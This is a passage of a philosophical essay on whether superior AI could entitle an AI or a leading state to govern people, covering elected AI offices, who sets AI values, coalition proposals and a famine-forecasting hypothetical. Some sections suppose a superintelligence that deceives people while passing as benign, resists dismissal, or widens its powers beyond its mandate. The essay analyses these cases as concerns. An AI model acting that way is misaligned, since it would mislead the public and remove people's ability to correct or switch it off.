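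Lazar's best example comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Health officials hoped phones could help them trace the contacts of infected people. Google and Apple, whose software runs nearly all smartphones, chose a design that protected privacy but couldn't feed information to human contact tracers. Lazar says the decision wasn't theirs to make, whether or not they struck the right balance, because weighing privacy against public health for a whole society was a job for democratic governments and their health authorities.

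The standard of proper authority applies to a wise AI as much as to a wise company. Lazar says that the more an institution shapes people's lives, the more important it is that authority over it come from those people. Good results can't supply that authority, just as a burglar who invests your savings brilliantly doesn't become your financial adviser. Lazar allows that a good enough purpose might override the objection. The people subject to the power would still have a complaint, even if it was outweighed. Defenders of the handoff could best describe their argument from scale as an override of this kind. It might show that letting AI rule was the least bad choice, but not that AI had a right to rule.

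Lazar also thinks that AI systems can hold power themselves, not just serve as tools. If a system can substantially affect people, could have acted differently and is outside anyone's effective control, it very likely has power over them. Its owner can't escape responsibility by blaming the machine, but regulating the owner may not be enough.

### What a very large gap would change

Many objections to rule by experts depend on the experts being human. The clearest is that they don't know enough. Tetlock's forecasters were often barely better than chance, and Temple's officials didn't know how much food a labourer needed. A superintelligence might know the harvest in every district and the likely effects of every policy. It would still have to learn from people what their lives were like, but it could ask all of them. Nobody would have to write a fair examination for voters either, because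 if the AI outranked everyone, there would be no need to rank citizens against each other.

A large gap in knowledge might also remove *self-interest*, though this is less certain. An AI has no pension to protect and no relatives to favor, but it may have goals of its own. Even the wisest system would usually have an owner with goals too, such as a company that wants to sell it.

Checking the ruler would be harder if the ruler were a superintelligence. In the earlier calculation about obeying experts, someone who is right 70 percent of the time gained from obeying if more than a third of the claimants they picked were infallible and the rest were right 55 percent of the time. But a superintelligence with bad aims would mislead people deliberately rather than make random mistakes. Suppose it passed for a good one and led people to the right choice only 10 percent of the time. To gain from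 obeying, they would then need to pick the infallible system more than two thirds of the time. A larger gap in knowledge makes a good system slightly more valuable, but it also makes a bad system much better at passing for a good one.

This also weakens the best argument for expert authority, Raz's view that people should obey whoever helps them act on their own reasons. Rost considers this view the most promising route to legitimate AI rule, because people could judge a system by its record without following its reasoning. But to judge the record, they need some idea of what would have happened without the system. If the system has reshaped the whole economy, nobody can make that comparison, and it may also have influenced the statistics people use. Control over information would be a greater danger for the same reason.

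Even if an AI knew far more than any human, the requirement that a ruler's power be acceptable to all reasonable people would mostly still apply. In mathematics, a large enough gap in knowledge overcomes reasonable doubt, and someone who rejected a proof verified by the proof checker Lean would need a very good explanation. But political decisions also depend on what is worth pursuing. A devout Muslim can agree that an AI is the best mathematician and economist in history and still doubt that it is the best judge of how she should live. As long as nobody can check moral wisdom the way Lean checks proofs, the AI's greater knowledge doesn't seem to make her doubt less reasonable. Even if she came to accept that the AI was wiser, she could deny that wisdom gives it a right to rule her.

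Some objections from *equality* would remain. If no human owned or directed the AI, Kolodny's objection would not apply, but Christiano's still would in part, as with the machine that replaced the Regent. Ordinary adults would also still be competent enough to be entitled to run their own lives, even if something far more competent existed.

### Voting for a ruler that people can dismiss

Perhaps a people could authorise an AI to govern them, as a patient authorises a surgeon to operate. Suppose a country holds a referendum on letting an AI run its electricity network for five years, and 60 percent vote in favour. The other 40 percent would be bound by the result, as a minority normally is in a democracy. The AI would hold a public office, much as the governor of a central bank does. Voters would have chosen it for its knowledge, but its authority would come from their vote.

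Election is the most plausible way for an AI to gain authority over people, and for a limited task it seems unobjectionable. It would be much more doubtful for an office that covered everything. Ingham's slave who chooses his next master remains a slave, and voters who elected an absolute ruler would be in a similar position after the election. They also couldn't vote on behalf of people not yet born, which is a strong reason for authority to expire after a few years unless voters renew it, as Rost's proposal requires. Expiry would also let people remove the AI without having to prove that it had failed.

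An AI with limited powers can also become a general ruler step by step, without anyone voting for that outcome. Rost describes how legislators who had seen the AI run one service well would reasonably give it another. In an emergency it might act beyond its mandate, and a grateful public would forgive it. Many problems also overlap, so a system in charge of electricity would have good reasons to get involved in housing and transport. Each step might be democratic and sensible.

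#### Whether the power to withdraw would be real

A constitution can give voters the right to dismiss an AI, but they also need the power to enforce that right. Rost considers several reasons why a superintelligence might accept dismissal. It might want to accept correction, or conclude by its own reasoning that doing so was wise. Engineers might have built it so that it couldn't resist. It might also be too weak to resist, although a system that weak would hardly count as a superintelligence.

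On Pettit's view of freedom, it matters why the AI would step down. If it would do so only because it is willing to, people govern themselves by its permission, even if it never refuses. They would have real control only if it couldn't resist, and Rost says nobody has shown how to guarantee this for such a capable system.

People would also have to be able to manage without the AI after switching it off. In 458 BC the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator to deal with a military crisis, and he resigned after sixteen days. Rome still had the consuls and Senate that had been governing two weeks earlier. A country that had relied on an AI for thirty years might have no engineers who understood its power stations and no officials who had ever written a budget. Its citizens could vote to switch the system off, but doing so would be reckless. To keep that option open, they would have to go on training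 people for work the AI did better, and accept the expense.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that an early handover should be reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention, but opposes giving people a veto over the AI's decisions, because letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's moves wouldn't improve his chess. The two positions are consistent, since a client can dismiss a lawyer without rewriting her arguments. But the chess example assumes a shared goal, since Carlsen and the beginner both want to win. Even with that shared goal, Carlsen would have no right to move the pieces in the beginner's own game, however many games he would save.

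The essay expects the AI's most valuable decisions to be ones that people strongly oppose, such as drastic action on behalf of wild animals. If voters could really withdraw the AI's power, they would do so over these decisions. The AI could keep their support by avoiding such decisions, but then much of the promised benefit would be lost. If it made them anyway, the benefit would depend on voters being unable to stop it. A defender could hope that the AI would persuade people first. That would be the best outcome, and people would then have made the decision themselves.

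### Who should choose its values

Before anyone could vote an AI into office, somebody would have to decide what values it should act on. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), the philosophers André Steingrüber and Kevin Baum ask whether experts in ethics or the people the AI will affect should make that decision. They call leaving it to the experts epistocratic, so the dispute about who should rule extends to who should choose the AI's values.

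Steingrüber and Baum consider two kinds of argument for involving the public, that it might lead to better values and that it might prevent a few people from imposing their values on everyone else. They think experts face a gap in justification, because nobody knows for certain which moral view is right or how to settle the matter. A democratic process is meant to fill this gap politically, by giving people a reason to accept the result even if they doubt it is correct.

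Steingrüber and Baum also see serious problems with leaving everything to the public, because a vote doesn't by itself stop an AI from coercing people wrongly. Suppose 70 percent of a country vote that medical AI should never discuss assisted dying. Experts could warn voters that the rule would also stop the AI from answering a frightened patient's questions about the law. But even a well-informed majority would be deciding what the other 30 percent could ask it. They conclude that experts and the public may each be insufficient alone, and they favour combining the two and adding safeguards against any one AI gaining a monopoly. With several medical systems to choose from, the 30 percent could take their questions elsewhere. They couldn't do that if a single system had replaced all the others and the human doctors too.

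## Whether better AI could entitle one state to rule another people

Even if a country settles who chooses its AI's values, a neighbour may have far better AI. The neighbour could then claim a right to defend itself, to stop other states from building dangerous systems, or to govern another people on the grounds that it would govern them better. Each claim needs a different argument, but it is easy to mistake support for one as support for another.

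A state might claim a right to defend itself, to stop others from building something dangerous, or to rule another people because it would govern them better. Only the last claim rests on superior knowledge, and it is the one Mill made about India. A state may resist an invasion even if it knows less than the invader. A right to stop others from building something depends on how dangerous it is. If a man keeps dynamite in his cellar, his neighbours may take it away, and they may need a chemist to identify it, but neither they nor the chemist may make his other decisions for him.

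### What the proposals for a democratic lead claim

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. *The Hopium Wars* (2024), by the physicist Max Tegmark, quotes the central passage. The coalition would use military superiority as a stick and, as a carrot, share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy for promoting democracy, much as the American Atoms for Peace programme shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s.

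This plan would put pressure on other governments rather than replace them. A country that accepted the offer would keep its own parliament and tax laws. But if only the coalition could supply certain cures, a poor country with a sick population could hardly refuse its terms, and the more detailed those terms became, the less that country would govern itself.

The essay also contains something close to the knowledge tenet. In a passage on poverty that North (2025) reproduces with sceptical comments, Amodei says that intelligence helps in making the decisions that make countries rich, so AI can probably make them better than people do now. In his "dream scenario", developing economies grow by 20 percent a year, with half of that coming from "AI-enabled economic decisions". He doesn't say that whoever owns the AI should make those decisions. North asks who would empower a group of very clever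 people to act on their conclusions, and suspects that the group would badly misjudge how much everyone else would dispute those conclusions.

Amodei later wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that a coalition with predominance in AI could "contain" autocracies as well as defend itself, and warned that democratic governments might turn the same tools on their own citizens. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* described a coalition of sovereign states, "with each nation retaining full authority over its own affairs". Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China so that democracies set the rules for AI. It also says the company doesn't seek to undermine the interests of the Chinese people. None of these essays claims that better AI would entitle one state to govern another people.

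Part of the proposal does go beyond self-defence. Amodei wants the coalition to limit what autocracies do to their own people with AI, and democracies to use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an article in the magazine Current Affairs, objects that authoritarianism concerns a country's internal affairs, and that anyone worried about defence should ask whether the country is aggressive. This is a fair point about self-defence, though Amodei could answer that an autocracy with far better AI might become impossible to resist before it had attacked anyone.

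Weakening a police state is still different from governing its people. Amodei also sets out a stronger position, that autocracy is unacceptable once powerful AI exists. Anyone who holds that position should reject foreign rule too, because a people that can't vote out its foreign rulers lives under an autocracy, even if those rulers govern democratically at home.

A right to stop dangerous AI development raises a problem familiar from colonial rule, because the state that leads in AI gains from declaring its rivals' systems too dangerous. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) argues that rules are legitimate only if the countries expected to follow them help to write them, and complains that Amodei's June essay mentions developing countries only as recipients of benefits. Ryan prefers the model of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors, which had to work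 for rivals as well as friends. The treaty is a mixed example. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other members, but those members agreed to it, and the inspectors' authority covers only nuclear material.

Tegmark objects to the whole race. He thinks people are closer to building AI that matches them at essentially every mental task than they are to controlling it. If he is right, the state that won the race wouldn't rule anybody, because it would have lost control of its own AI.

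### A famine forecast

None of these writers claims that a state may rule another people because it would govern them better, so examining that claim requires a hypothetical case. Suppose State A's AI forecasts famines in State B far more reliably than B's own ministries do. A would not have the ignorance that undermined British rule in India, but it could still have the self-interest. The case also leaves open whether knowledge would have been enough to justify British rule. A could publish its forecasts, advise B's government, lend it the system or take over its food policy.

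Suppose B faces twenty threatened famines over several decades. Its ministries predict ten of them in time, and A's system predicts eighteen. The rest of the table assumes that B responds to more of the warnings the more A helps.

| Arrangement | Famines foreseen | Famines prevented |
|---|---|---|
| B relies on its own ministries | 10 | 9 |
| A publishes its forecasts | 18 | 13 |
| A also advises B's government | 18 | 15 |
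| A lends B the system | 18 | 17 |
| A takes over food policy | 18 | 18 |

When A publishes its famine forecasts, B gets every forecast that A would use to govern it. A takeover wouldn't let anyone foresee more famines. Any further benefit would have to come from A's power to act on the warnings, so A must explain why B wouldn't act on them itself.

If B's ministers distrust a foreign forecast, they could question A's scientists or, better, run the system on records of past harvests and see how often it was right. Its record on new harvests is harder to judge, because a warning that leads B to import grain in time looks afterwards like a false alarm. If B has no money for grain, A can send some. In the worst case, B's government is content to let a hostile province starve. Outsiders may then have a strong case for getting food to the province, and Ypi leaves open when they may intervene against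 a tyrant. But A would have much the same case if it had read about the famine in a newspaper. The ministers' conduct would justify stepping in, and A's better forecasting would only give somewhat earlier notice of it.

In the last row, a takeover prevents one more famine than lending does. That difference matters, especially to someone who judges governments purely by results, because a single famine can kill a great many people. But the result depends on foreigners running B's food policy without mistakes. Farmers who resent them may hide grain, and Mill himself conceded that foreign officials are slow to learn what local people know. If A's officials bungled only two of their eighteen responses, a takeover would do worse than lending.

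A forecast also doesn't settle what to do about a bad harvest. Closing the border to grain exports lowers prices in the towns and hurts the farmers who would have sold abroad. Paying for imports may mean spending less on schools. Even if A's system predicted the effects of each policy very well, the people of B would still have to decide how much schooling to give up for cheaper bread.

The milder arrangements carry risks too. Merchants who read that a harvest will fail may hoard grain and push up the price, which is a reason to warn the ministries a little before the public. But a long delay would help a government that wanted to hide the famine, and Sen's argument about elections depends on voters hearing about hunger. A's advisers might also favour plans that involve buying A's grain.

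The danger of lending is that the owner can take the system back. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models. If B had dismissed its own forecasters and relied on a service like that, it would need another government's permission to plan its food supply. B would be safer if it had a copy of the system on its own computers and kept a few forecasters who could work without it.

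### Whose knowledge it is

The British claimed that they themselves knew more than Indians, but officials in a state A with better AI may know no more about state B's harvests than B's own officials do. Suppose A's system predicts that B's northern provinces will run out of food in March, for reasons too complicated for anyone to follow. A's minister can see the prediction and the system's past record, but so can any farmer in B with a phone if A shares them. Even the engineers may not be able to explain the prediction, because training an AI is, according to Amodei, more like "growing" something than "building" it.

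The minister's competence comes from the AI system. He is like the owner of the only barometer in a fishing village, who can predict storms better than his neighbours without knowing any more about the weather. The fishermen would be foolish to ignore the barometer, but owning it does not entitle him to command their boats. If knowing better did give anyone a right to run B's food policy, that right would seem to belong to the system, and the case for rule by AI has its own problems.

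People follow a health minister's rules in an epidemic even if she can't read a paper on virology. Her authority comes from her office, which her own country's voters can take away from her party. A's minister holds no office in B, so A can't justify his rule there by objecting that ministers everywhere rely on experts they don't understand. He would need superior knowledge to make up for having no office, and he doesn't have it.

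A better reply is that A's staff have years of experience with the system. They may know that it overestimates harvests after a flood, or that it does badly with one kind of millet. B would be unwise to ignore this expertise, but it is expertise about a tool, like that of a manufacturer's engineers who install a turbine. It gives A's staff a claim to be consulted, and they could teach most of it to B's forecasters in a season or two.

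### Closing the gap by copying

A country short of surgeons needs years to train more, and Mill thought a people might need far longer to become fit for self-government. An AI model can be copied much faster. What it has learned is stored in its *weights*, the numbers its developers adjust in training, and anyone may download the weights of an *open-weight* model.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight models and closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. He took an open-weight model's score on a common index and looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

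Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released. None of these estimates measured famine forecasting. Still, if a lead in publicly available AI gave a state the right to rule, that right would lapse within a year on these estimates, and sooner on Raschka's.

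A could answer that it will keep its lead, because its own AI improves while B is catching up. That lead might be decisive in a war. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. But B doesn't have to forecast famines better than A to be a competent country. If B's copy foresees seventeen of the twenty and A's newest version foresees eighteen, B is competent and only slightly less well informed than A. Denmark may run its hospitals a little better than Norway, or the other way round, but nobody thinks either should therefore govern the other.

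A country that copies a model's weights still needs chips and electricity to run them. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter export controls would leave America with roughly 11 times more computing power than China's AI industry. For many public purposes, though, a country needs far less computing power than the leading companies have. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code.

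If A could share its system safely but chooses not to, it is partly responsible for the gap, so it can hardly use the gap to justify ruling. Anthropic wants to widen the gap with China, but the reasons it gives are defence and safety, and those have to be judged on their own merits.

### When sharing is too dangerous

Some systems may be too dangerous to share. A general model that is good at forecasting famines may also be good at breaking into computers. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 created working attacks on the Firefox browser from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Anthropic points out that once a model's weights are public, anyone can remove its safeguards. The model's developer also can't recall the copies. These are strong reasons for A to keep some weights to itself, even if B's government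 is friendly.

They are not reasons for A to take over B's food policy, because A can keep the weights, run the system on B's data and send B the results. A could also build a smaller model that does little besides forecast harvests. This would be what Tegmark calls "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps with specific goals. If B worries that A will cut off the forecasts, an international agency could run the system for every country that wants forecasts.

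A might abuse the excuse by calling every useful system dangerous, much as empires kept declaring their subjects unready for independence before Resolution 1514. So someone other than A should check the claim. Ryan would give the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems to a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition. Such a body will be hard to set up. Negotiations on inspections for biological weapons collapsed in 2001, after a decade of work, when the United States rejected the draft.

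It is harder to know what A should do when even the results are dangerous. Suppose its system discovers that terrorists could easily turn a cheap fertiliser, sold throughout B, into a terrible weapon. A can't explain publicly why farmers should stop using the fertiliser without telling terrorists what to buy. It could tell a few of B's officials in confidence, as governments already do with intelligence about planned attacks, and B could ban the fertiliser under its own law. If those officials were likely to build the weapon themselves, A might be justified in stopping the shipments without giving its reasons. But it would be acting to prevent an attack, and its secret knowledge would not entitle it to decide other matters in B, such as the price of bread.
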